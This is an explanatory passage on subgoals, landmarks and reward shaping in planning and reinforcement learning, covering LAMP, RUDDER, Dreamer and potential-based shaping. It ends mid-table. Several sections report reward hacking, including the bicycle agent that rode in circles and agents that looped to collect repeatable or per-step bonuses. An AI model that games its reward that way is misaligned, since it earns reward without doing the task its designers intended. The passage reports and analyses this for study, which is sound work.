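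Their planner, LAMP, builds on a standard method called UCT. Before each action, UCT simulates many possible continuations, called rollouts, and uses the results to estimate the value of each available action. It favours actions that have done well so far but also keeps trying neglected ones. LAMP estimates two values for every action, one for reaching the next landmark and one for reaching the final goal. It then chooses the action with the highest

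α × (value for the landmark) + (1 − α) × (value for the goal).

The weight α sets how greedily LAMP pursues the next landmark. At 0, LAMP ignores the landmarks and is the same as UCT, and at 1 it considers only the next landmark when choosing actions.

Suppose a quick route to the landmark has a landmark value of 1 but a goal value of 1/8, because the path afterwards is longer. A slower route has a landmark value of 1/2 and a goal value of 1/4. The routes score equally when α is 0.2, and a greedier planner, with a higher α, takes the quick route instead of the slower one.

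Chan and colleagues used six kinds of task, five values of α and between 5 and 5,000 rollouts per decision. They ran each combination 75 times and stopped any run that reached 200 actions. In three kinds of task, the agent could always recover from a mistake. The other three contained dead ends, states from which it could no longer reach the goal. The table gives results from three individual problems.

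| Problem and measure | Rollouts | α = 0 (UCT) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that may slip: average number of actions | 100 | 113.4 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 72.0 |
| Same problem | 5,000 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Blocks that may explode: share of runs that succeed | 1,000 | 31% | 43% | 59% | 8% |
| Car with unreliable tyres: share of runs that succeed | 1,000 | 100% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

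Where mistakes were reversible, landmarks helped most when the planner had few rollouts. The advantage shrinks with more rollouts because UCT eventually finds the best policy without landmarks. LAMP did significantly better than UCT on 25 of the 29 problems without dead ends, but on only 11 of the 29 with dead ends.

In the exploding blocks problem, landmarks were useful as guidance but poor as the sole objective. Putting a moderate weight on landmarks nearly doubled UCT's success rate, while pursuing landmarks alone cut it to about a quarter of the original rate. The best weight also varied with the problem and the number of rollouts, so a designer can't rely on one value for every case.

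The car problem was designed as a worst case. Each move has a 50% risk of a flat tyre, and only some places have spares. The quickest way to the first landmark leads onto roads where a flat tyre may leave the car stranded, but there is another route to the goal that is safe. Even a weight of 0.2 drew the planner away from the safe route in most runs. The landmark was genuine, since the car has to satisfy it on the safe route too, but the planner cannot tell from a landmark which way of reaching it is safe.

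### What separate planning saves

Designers accept these risks because planning sub-steps separately can greatly reduce the search. Suppose an agent has *b* choices at every step and the goal is *d* steps away. A search that tries everything examines about *b*^*d* sequences. If *k* evenly spaced landmarks divide the route, with the goal as the last of them, Chan and colleagues calculate that the number falls to about *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*). With 3 choices, 12 steps and 4 landmarks, the search examines 4 × 3³ = 108 sequences instead of 3¹², or 531,441. This is the best case, in which every way of reaching one landmark leaves the next equally close.

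Experiments suggest that single subgoals are often easy to reach. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard benchmark problems into 37,921 tasks with one goal fact each. They ran a search that does not use the goal for guidance. Its first pass keeps a new state only if it contains a fact the search has not seen before, and later passes also keep states that contain a new small combination of facts. This method solved 34,627 of the tasks (91%), while ordinary breadth-first search, which discards only exact repeats, solved 8,762. More than half the tasks came from a single domain, in which an agent visits the squares of a grid, so it heavily influences the overall percentages. But the pattern was not limited to that domain, since in most domains the method never had to consider combinations of more than two facts.

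Lipovetzky and Geffner then applied the same search to the original problems, achieving one goal fact at a time while keeping the earlier ones. Before accepting each new fact, the planner checks whether the remaining goals are still reachable without undoing those already achieved. The check is fast because it uses the relaxed task.

In the three-block problem, this check rejects both tempting first steps. Once A is on B, the agent cannot clear B without undoing that subgoal, and if it puts B on C while C is still on A, it cannot free A without undoing that one. The planner keeps searching until it finds the state with C on the table and B on top of it. The check also rejects posting the key while the door is locked, because no action could then open the door.

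This planner and one guided by the additive estimate both solved all 50 problems in a block-stacking benchmark, but this planner's plans averaged 48 actions and the other's averaged 123. In Depots, a warehouse domain, it solved 21 of 22 problems and the other planner solved 11. However, the check cannot detect every dead end, because the relaxed task may have a solution when the real one does not. The planner can therefore commit to a state from which it cannot reach the goal, and it never backtracks from a subgoal it has accepted. In the NoMystery domain, it solved none of the 20 problems, while the other planner solved 6.

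## How does a learning agent discover a step that is never rewarded?

A planner finds the key by working backwards from the locked door. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no model to work backwards through, so it must pick up the key before it has any evidence that the key is useful. This creates two problems. The first is exploration, which means completing the whole chain of steps once with no reward along the way. The second is credit assignment, which means working out afterwards which earlier actions made the reward possible.

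### Completing the chain by chance

An untrained agent acts roughly at random. Suppose a task has four steps, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ends the attempt. It then completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average. Every failed attempt gets a reward of 0, whether the agent failed at the first step or the last, so the agent can't tell from the reward how close it came. If each step had its own reward, and the agent always repeated a step once it had been rewarded, it would need about 10 attempts per step, or 40 in all.

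An agent that acts at random is exponentially less likely to complete a chain of steps as the chain gets longer. In the video game Minecraft, where players mine materials and build tools, breaking a block of wood means holding down a mouse button for hundreds of time steps. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of doing this for 400 steps in a row. They made the blocks break faster so that their agent could learn the game.

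### Tracing the reward back

Once the agent has succeeded, it can begin to learn which actions matter. A standard method is one-step temporal-difference learning. After each action, the agent re-estimates that action's value as the reward it just received plus 0.9 times its current estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose all the estimates in the key-and-door task start at 0, and the agent always replaces the old estimate with the new one.

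| Successful runs so far | Pick up the key | Open the door | Enter the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

When the agent picks up the key in the first run, its estimate for opening the door is still 0, so the estimate for the key stays at 0 too. Value moves back one step per successful run. This slow credit assignment also makes exploration harder, because picking up the key looks no better than waiting until the end of the third run, and the agent has to pick it up by chance each time.

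In practice, agents move each estimate only part of the way toward its new value, because a single outcome may not be typical. If the agent moves a tenth of the way, the key's estimate after three successes is about 0.0008 instead of 0.81. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay before the reward.

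The agent learns faster with a longer trace, which is a fading record of its recent actions. When a reward arrives, the agent updates its estimates for all the actions in the trace at once. The setting λ determines how fast the trace fades. With λ at 0, only the latest action gets credit, as in the table. If λ is 0.9 and each update completely replaces the old estimate, a single successful run raises the estimate for opening the door to 0.81 and for picking up the key to about 0.66. With λ at 1, the same run gives both actions their correct values, 0.9 for opening the door and 0.81 for picking up the key.

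The drawback of a long trace is noise. An action gets credit or blame for everything that happens after it, including events it had no influence on, so the agent needs many runs to average out the coincidences.

An agent can be good at credit assignment and still fail at exploration. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports results on BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks scored from 0 to 1. The paper's agent, Dreamer, learns a model of its surroundings. PPO and DQN are widely used general-purpose methods.

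| Agent | Credit assignment | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Dreamer | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| DQN | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Bootstrapped DQN keeps several sets of value estimates and follows one of them for a whole run, so it tries consistent courses of action. Ordinary DQN explores only by occasionally taking a random action. On Deep Sea, a task in which one long sequence of correct moves leads to the main reward, bootstrapped DQN scored 1.00 and the other three agents scored 0.00.

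### Bottlenecks that earn nothing

Researchers often blame such failures on sparse rewards. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, argue that the position of the rewards matters more than their number, and that tasks are hard when the necessary steps earn nothing. They treat a task as a graph, with a point for each state and an edge for each possible transition, and define three terms:

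- Reward density is the number of edges that pay more than the usual reward, normally zero, divided by the number of all edges. Rewards are sparse if the density is above 0 but far below 1.
- A bottleneck is a smallest possible set of edges whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal.
- A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its edges pays more than the usual reward.

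Suppose the key task has three states before the goal, and in each the agent can only wait or take the next correct step. The graph then has six edges, one of which gives a reward, so the density is 1/6. Picking up the key is a bottleneck because the agent cannot reach the room without that edge. It has zero-incentive dynamics because it gives no reward.

This definition of a bottleneck can miss necessary steps because it counts only the smallest cut. If the agent could pick up the key with either hand, with the same result, that step would have two edges, while opening the door would still have one. Picking up the key would then no longer be a bottleneck, even though the agent would still need the key. The definition of a landmark avoids this problem because it refers to the fact of having the key, however many ways there are to get it.

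To test density as a measure of difficulty, Molinghen and Lenaerts used a grid of 25 squares with 101 edges. Three of the edges lead to the exit and give a reward, so the density is 3/101, or 2.97%. They removed up to four unrewarded edges, which raised the density to 3.09%, and let an agent move at random for 200,000 steps in each version. The agent reached the exit less often as the density rose. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the graph's caption and the paper's conclusion both match this result.

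Removing any unrewarded edge raises the reward density by definition, because the number of rewarded edges stays the same while the total number of edges falls. If the removed edges helped the agent reach the exit, success becomes rarer. Removing the option to stand still would also raise the density, but it would probably help the agent. The experiment is a valid counterexample to the claim that reward density determines difficulty, but it doesn't show whether denser rewards usually help.

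The larger experiment uses a grid game with four agents and three laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, but getting past a laser earns nothing. A death gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode.

Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five methods on this map for 4 million time steps, repeating each with 16 random seeds. Two of the methods, MASER and HAVEN, look for subgoals. MASER selects states that it predicts will lead to high rewards, and HAVEN uses a high-level policy to assign subgoals to individual agents. Neither did better than VDN, a simpler method that doesn't use subgoals and had already failed on this map in earlier work.

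Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that both methods need rewards to recognise a subgoal. This is plausible especially for MASER, because its expected rewards come from experience. If the agents have never earned anything by passing a laser, a state behind the laser looks no better than a state in front of it. The same problem applies to the key while its estimated value is still 0. When the researchers added a reward for each crossing, all five methods solved the task, so the networks could learn it.

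A further experiment varied how soon the added reward arrived. On a smaller map with two lasers, the researchers trained VDN with a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, using potential-based shaping, a method that leaves the best policy unchanged. They delayed the reward by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps and ran 30 seeds for each delay. The delay did not change the total reward, because agents received any pending rewards when time ran out. The sooner the reward came, the better the agents' policy.

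The agents given added rewards also received an extra input, a count of the steps since each crossing. Some of their advantage over agents without added rewards may come from this count. The comparison between delays is unaffected, since the agents had the count in all five cases.

The evidence comes from small grids where several agents must cooperate. One agent has to stand in a beam while the others walk past, so the agents must coordinate as well as learn a step that earns no reward. The paper concludes that no existing method overcomes zero-incentive dynamics, but its experiments don't fully support this. On the laser map, it tested two methods that look for subgoals but none that reward novelty, redistribute rewards or learn a model. Bootstrapped DQN's perfect score on Deep Sea also suggests that better exploration can be enough to learn some long chains of steps.

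### Remedies without hand-written bonuses

A designer who knows which steps are necessary can reward them. Other methods don't need that knowledge, but some help only with exploration and others only with credit assignment.

An **option** is a small policy, with rules for where it can start and when it ends, that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. Suppose one option reliably performs the first two steps of the four-step task, and the agent picks it one time in ten. The agent then needs only three correct choices, so its chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

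The agent still needs to know which options would be useful. One approach is to look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, in a graph of the states the agent has visited. This requires no reward, but the doorway appears in the graph only if the agent has already gone through it. Molinghen and Lenaerts adapted one such method to several agents and let them explore a very simple map at random for a million steps. The method found the bottleneck clearly with one agent and less clearly with two, but missed it with three. The computing time also grew exponentially with the number of agents.

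Another approach is to compare successful runs with failed ones and look for states that only the successful runs share. Having the key would stand out immediately, but the agent needs some successes first.

The agent can also receive a **novelty bonus**, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest version counts the visits to each state and shrinks the bonus with each visit, for example to 1/√*n* on the *n*th. When there are too many states to count, a neural network can predict something about each new state, and its prediction error serves as a measure of novelty. The first time the agent picks up the key, it enters a new state and gets a bonus. Opening the door brings another, so the agent can learn the chain one step at a time.

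The bonus does not distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Picking up an umbrella beside the key also produces a new state, so it earns the same bonus as picking up the key. Bonuses can also change which policy is best. And because they fade, the agent may lose a skill before it needs it. In an example from Molinghen and Lenaerts, an agent must learn both to swim and to climb. A bonus may get it to learn swimming first, but it can forget how to swim while learning to climb.

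The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a well-known test of exploration because the player must get past a series of obstacles before scoring any points. In the 2023 comparison by Hafner and colleagues, an experienced human player scored 4,753, PPO 2,368 and Dreamer 1,852. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, scored 0, although it far outscored the human on most other Atari games. None of the three programs was designed specifically for exploration. Recordings of human play helped greatly with this game, according to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, since a program that learns from them does not have to find the route by chance.

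Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER, a method that assigns credit to individual steps through return redistribution. They train a neural network to read a run from the beginning and, after each step, predict the run's total reward. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step.

Suppose the network predicts 0.1 at the start of the key task, 0.5 once the agent has the key, 0.9 once the door is open and 1 when the agent is inside. Picking up the key immediately earns 0.4, opening the door 0.4 and entering 0.1. Together with the initial 0.1, this adds up to the original reward of 1. If the agent picks up the key and then stands still until time runs out, it earns 0.4 for the key and loses 0.5 when the prediction drops to 0, which brings the total to 0 once the initial 0.1 is included. Every run keeps its original total, so the best policies remain the same.

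In one test, the agent had to walk to a bomb and defuse it. Defusing it brought a reward of 1,000 with a probability of one half, but only at the end of the episode. The agent received a small penalty for each step towards the bomb and a small reward for each step away from it. RUDDER learned the task faster than the other methods tested, and its advantage over a method with long eligibility traces grew roughly exponentially with the delay.

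The results were less clear-cut on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to a version of PPO. The combination had a higher final score than PPO alone in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays. RUDDER also has to train an additional network, has difficulty with very long runs, and can assign rewards to irrelevant steps when its predictions are wrong.

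*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) briefly describes simpler variants. One divides the total reward equally among the steps of a run. Over many runs, this still favours picking up the key, because every successful run contains that step. Another learns step rewards by matching a random sample of a run's steps to its total. All these methods need runs with different outcomes, so they cannot produce the first success. Training language-model agents on the outcome of a long run raises the same question of which steps deserve credit.

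**Planning in a learned model.** Dreamer learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then trains its policy on simulated sequences of about 15 steps, using a value estimate to account for later rewards. Once the agent has opened the door a few times, the model can learn that the key opens it, and the agent can practise the sequence many times in simulation. But a learned model starts without the rule about the key, which a person would write into a symbolic planner's model. If the agent has never tried the key in the lock, the model has no data on what would happen. This is consistent with Dreamer's low exploration score.

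### From a log to a diamond

Minecraft has a much longer chain of necessary steps. To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, and so on back to chopping wood. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Dreamer was, to their knowledge, the first program to collect diamonds without human recordings or a staged curriculum. It did so in all ten training runs, each lasting 100 million time steps, while the three other methods they tried found none.

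Dreamer received rewards for intermediate steps on the way to the diamond. *Scientific American*'s account emphasises that the agent explores the game on its own, and quotes Hafner describing "a long chain of these milestones". In each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items. Eleven were prerequisites for the diamond, including a log, pickaxes of wood, stone and iron, and the materials and equipment for making them. The agent also received information on which milestones it had already reached.

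Without the milestone rewards, the diamond would hardly have affected the agent's early choices. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997 per time step, and 20 minutes of play is 24,000 steps. A reward of 1 that far away has a discounted value of about 5 × 10⁻³². For a milestone 1,000 steps away, the value is about 0.05, which is large enough to learn from.

Some necessary steps still earned no reward, such as finding trees, digging underground and collecting extra copies of certain items. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, for example, but only the first ingot earned a reward. Dreamer learned to get the other two because they led to the pickaxe, which had its own reward. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn short sequences of unrewarded steps between rewarded milestones, but it did not test whether an agent could discover the whole chain if only the diamond were rewarded.

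Even with the milestones, Dreamer obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training, as Hafner and colleagues reported in the 2023 version of the paper. Its average total reward was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the next best method.

A later version, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and on simulations from the model it had learned. They defined 20 tasks, each with its own reward, and during the test they prompted the agent to do the tasks in a fixed order. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is not directly comparable with the earlier version's, because Dreamer 4 had to use a mouse and keyboard and had twice as long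 per episode. It also needed to discover less on its own, since the recordings contained examples of the steps and the prompts gave their order.

### Steps that make no difference to the reward

All these methods depend on some connection between the step and a later reward, but a step required by a rule may have none. If honest customers receive their refunds with or without an identity check, RUDDER's prediction does not rise after the check, so the agent gets no reward for the check. The check is not a bottleneck either, because the agent can reach the payment without it. A novelty bonus may lead the agent to try the check a few times before the bonus fades. An agent can learn to make the check reliably only if its training includes impostors or a penalty for breaking the rule.

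Testing software before a release does affect the reward, but the agent can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a few runs. In the earlier example, where one release in ten is faulty, testing first is worth about twice as much as releasing at once. If the agent makes seven untested releases, however, there is a 48% chance that all seven are sound. Skipping the test then appears to be worth 1, the reward for a sound release, while testing can never appear to be worth more than 0.9 because of the extra step. The agent will discover its mistake only if it keeps releasing untested software until a faulty release brings a penalty of 5.

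## How can a sub-step be rewarded without changing the task?

A designer who knows that the agent needs the key can reward it for picking the key up, instead of waiting for it to discover this need by chance. Extra reward meant to speed up learning is called a shaping reward. The difficulty is to add it without making some other behavior yield more reward than entering the room.

### A bonus that the agent can collect again

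Suppose the agent receives a bonus *b* every time it picks up the key, and it can also drop the key. The discount factor is still 0.9, and entering the room still gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. An agent that goes straight to the room receives *b* for picking up the key and 0.81 for entering the room on its third action. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key forever receives *b* on every second action. Each bonus counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, so together they are worth *b* ÷ (1 − 0.81) = *b* ÷ 0.19.

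Repetition is worth more than finishing when *b* ÷ 0.19 is greater than *b* + 0.81, which happens when *b* exceeds 0.19. At a bonus of 0.2, repetition is worth 1.053 and finishing 1.01, so the best policy never opens the door. A bonus of 0.1 is safe, because repetition is then worth 0.526 and finishing 0.91. The safe limit is 1 − γ², where γ is the discount factor, so it shrinks as the agent gives more weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, the best policy stays at the key forever if the bonus is above about 0.02.

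In a classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites this work as a source on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

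A one-time bonus removes the loop, but it can still change which route the agent chooses. Suppose the room has a window that the agent can climb through in two actions. The window route is worth 0.9 and the key route 0.81, so the agent should use the window. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for the key raises the value of the key route to 1.01, so the agent fetches a key it does not need.

### Charging for lost progress

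Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a form of shaping that avoids both problems. The designer assigns every state a number called its potential, written Φ, which is a rough estimate of how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the task's own reward plus

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Suppose the potential is 0.2 when the agent has the key and is outside the room, and 0 otherwise.

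| Transition | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 |
| Drop the key | 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Open the door while holding the key | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 |
| Enter the room | 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

Picking up the key and dropping it again adds 0.18 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0, so the agent gains nothing however often it repeats the cycle. If it goes on to the room, the additions also sum to 0 (0.18 − 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.81 × 0.2), and finishing is still worth 0.81. But the agent gets an immediate reward for picking up the key, so it can learn this step before it has ever opened the door. Without the discount factor in the formula, the agent would gain 0.2 for picking up the key and lose only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for dropping it, a net gain of 0.02 per cycle.

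The proof that this works in general is short. Over three transitions, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After *N* transitions, the sum is γ^*N*Φ(*s*_*N*) − Φ(*s*₀). If the run ends there and the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 if the potentials are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.

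Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, because that amount depends only on the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. This also holds from any later state, so the best action in each state doesn't change either. Shaping of this kind cannot make an agent prefer an identity check if skipping the check earns more of the task's own reward.

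The potential must be 0 at the end of every run, a condition Müller and Kudenko credit to Grześ (2017), who studied tasks in which every run ends. Suppose the designer lets the potential stay at 0.2 when the agent enters the room with the key. The additions on that route then total 0.9³ × 0.2, or about 0.146, which raises its value from 0.81 to 0.956. The window route is still worth 0.9, so the agent again fetches a key it does not need. Setting the final potential to 0 makes the window route the more valuable one again.

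### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee an unchanged optimal policy if the designer assumes nothing else about the task, according to the summary in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021). Another bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, as the plain bonus of 0.1 for the key was above. But if entering the room gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, repetition would be worth 0.526 and finishing only 0.505, so the same bonus would change the optimal policy.

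Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that in any non-trivial environment, some harmless shaping rewards do not fit the usual potential form. This is compatible with the converse, which concerns rewards that are safe for every task. A designer who knows the task well may be able to use a wider range of bonuses, but must then show that each one is safe.

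### Where the potential comes from

The formula works with any bounded potential, even an unhelpful one, so the designer still has to find a useful one. The ideal choice is the true value of each state, although a designer who knew all these values would not need to train the agent. In the key-and-door task, the values are 0.81 at the start, 0.9 with the key and 1 with the door open. Using them as potentials gives every correct action a total reward of exactly 0, while waiting at the start gets −0.081 and dropping the key gets −0.171. The agent can then recognise a mistake from the next reward.

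In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) describe a related result by Wiewiora. If one agent receives shaping rewards and another instead starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates, both make the same updates from the same experience. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which the agent corrects as it learns.

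A plan is one source of such guesses. According to Schubert and colleagues, Grześ and Kudenko (2008) built potentials from plans in STRIPS notation, so that the potential rises as the agent advances through the plan. Okudo and Yamada instead ask people for an ordered list of subgoals and set the potential to a fixed weight times the number of subgoals reached. This potential depends on the agent's history as well as its present state. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, the count stays the same throughout. The terms still cancel, because the history at the end of one transition is the history at the start of the next.

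Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potential can also change during training, as long as the potential the formula subtracts when the agent leaves a state is the same one it added when the agent arrived.

A designer might want to mark an action, such as opening the door, as promising rather than a state, which makes the potential depend on the action. After the cancellation, the potential of the first action remains, and it differs from one action to another. The agent must therefore correct its learned values for this difference before it compares actions.

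Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed an extension that converts any ordinary shaping reward into a potential over states, actions and time. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed this conversion can change the optimal policy.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof covers how policies rank by true value, but not which policy an agent will have found after limited training or how soon it will find a good one. Okudo and Yamada's experiments illustrate how large the difference can be. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, connected by hallways, to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Ten people each chose two subgoals, mostly in the hallways. The researchers compared a potential that counts subgoals with a simpler one that is positive only while the agent stands on a subgoal.

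| Shaping | Average number of episodes until the agent needed fewer than 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Count of subgoals that people chose | 35.9 |
| Count of random subgoals | 37.7 |
| None | 53.9 |
| Positive only on the subgoal itself | 376 |

Only the differences from the last row were statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that a poor potential can hurt than that a good one helps. With the simpler potential, the agent receives its reward on entering a hallway and loses it as soon as it moves on. Random subgoals did nearly as well as those that people chose, perhaps because about 65% of the random ones lay on an optimal route. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to pick up a box, random subgoals seemed to slow learning.

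The size of the potential also matters. Okudo and Yamada found that a weight of 0.01 worked best in the four rooms and that a weight of 1, equal to the reward for the goal, could make learning worse. The key-and-door task suggests one reason. If holding the key has a potential of 2, entering the room gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, while waiting at the open door gives −0.2 per step. Entering is still the best action, since waiting forever gives −2 in total, but an agent whose value estimates all start at 0 will at first prefer to wait. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping the potential below the reward for the goal.

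Cancellation can also hide useful information from a learner. In an example by Schubert and colleagues, an agent must walk to a flag and grab it. The flag's position has a potential of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.7. During training, the agent reaches the flag but walks past without grabbing it. It gains 0.35 on arrival and loses 0.5 one step later, which is discounted to 0.35. The value of walking towards the flag is therefore 0, the same as if the agent had never been near it.

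Schubert and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, under which the agent may take a worse route but still ends up at the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and at most Δ, a limit below 1, for every step it spends elsewhere. If the discount factor is high enough, going to the goal and staying there yields more total discounted reward than staying away forever. For example, if Δ is 0.5 and the best policy is sure to reach the goal by step 10, a discount factor above 0.926 is enough. The argument requires a goal that keeps giving reward, so it does not apply to a room that gives a reward once and ends the run.

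Schubert and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table, with rewards based on a rough plan that the robot could not follow exactly. They trained 40 agents with each kind of reward. Under the weaker guarantee, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 training runs. With potential-based shaping or no shaping, no agent did so after 1,500. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to potential-based shaping, because they multiplied the potential by 50. It could therefore reach 25 in a task where the reward for reaching the goal was 1, although they report that this scale performed robustly in their tuning experiments.

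Forbes and colleagues found a similar conflict in *Montezuma's Revenge* between keeping the best policy unchanged and helping the agent learn. They compared methods for preventing a novelty bonus from changing the best policy. One method gives the bonuses during the run and subtracts them all at the end. Because later rewards are discounted, canceling a bonus 1,000 steps later at a discount factor of 0.99 requires subtracting about 23,000 times the original amount. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Agents trained with a version that subtracts each bonus one step later did better, but still scored significantly less than those given the unmodified bonus. Another method gradually reduces the bonus to zero, and its agents lost much of their early progress as the bonus disappeared.

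Forbes and colleagues' own method adjusts the bonus only when it would make the agent prefer a different action from the one that is better for the real task, and then just enough to restore the original preference. All three versions scored higher than the plain novelty bonus, but the difference was significant for only one. The method relies on the agent's estimates of what each action is worth in the real task, which are poor early in training, so the best version introduces the correction gradually.

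### Potentials from a vision-language model

To avoid designing a potential by hand, Müller and Kudenko used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to compare pairs of pictures of a robot at work. For each pair, the model chose the picture closer to a goal such as "Open the microwave door." They trained a smaller network on these choices to produce a score, scaled the score to between 0 and 0.9, and used it as the potential. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. For the kitchen tasks, they instructed the model to compare the object first and, if it had not moved, to prefer the picture in which the gripper was closer to it. Reaching for the handle could therefore raise the potential before the door moved.

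They trained agents on seven tasks, with five runs for each method. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and their answers were often wrong. On 10,000 comparisons per task, accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening the microwave, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, regardless of what it showed. Even so, agents with this potential learned faster than agents without shaping, though the improvement was slight on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance.

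Adding a learned score of this kind directly to the reward worked about as well for the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning in three other tasks, and errors in the answers could lead the agent to settle on a worse policy. The comparison supports using potentials in practice, since wrong answers then mainly slow learning.

In another test, on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate. When every answer was wrong, the agents tended to start more slowly than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. Correct guidance cannot explain this, because the potential was steering them away from the goal. The researchers suggest that the added rewards made the agents explore more, which may also account for part of the gain with real models.

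### Reward functions that language models write

A language model can also write the shaping reward as a short program. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* on several grid tasks, including an 8 × 8 version of *Door Key*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of the task, and it wrote a function that could reward events such as picking up the key. They then trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes, using ten random seeds. In a second condition, they ran up to three short trials before this training and let the model revise its function after each one, using the results and warnings about likely faults.

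| Shaping reward on the 8 × 8 task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Language model, written once | 58.3% |
| Language model, revised after trials | 97.6% |
| Written by people | 100% |

The 58.3% figure is an average of very uneven results, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They estimated that the choice of reward function accounted for 96% of the variation (uncertainty range 66% to 100%).

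One of the bad functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Another function sensibly gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step that the agent held the key with the door still closed. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, 0.01 per step is worth up to 1 in total, as much as the largest possible reward for finishing. Agents succeeded in 29% of episodes in the first trial of this function. After the model removed the reward for holding the key and made other changes over several revisions, the success rate in full training was 99%.

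One-time milestones prevent this kind of accumulation, and the revised functions commonly used them. These milestones are still ordinary bonuses, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they can change which route is best. The experiment did not require the functions to have the potential form. Shaping did not help in a task where the agent had to cross a gap in a stream of lava. Agents succeeded in 64% of episodes without shaping, 38% with a function written once and 54% with a revised one.

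The large gain from revision in *Door Key* may simply be due to the instructions for revising, which warned against per-step bonuses, while the original instructions did not. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison that gave the model the same advice and a full description of the interface from the start. They also added two stronger models and *KeyCorridor*, another grid task.

| Model | Task | Written once, with advice | Revised after trials |
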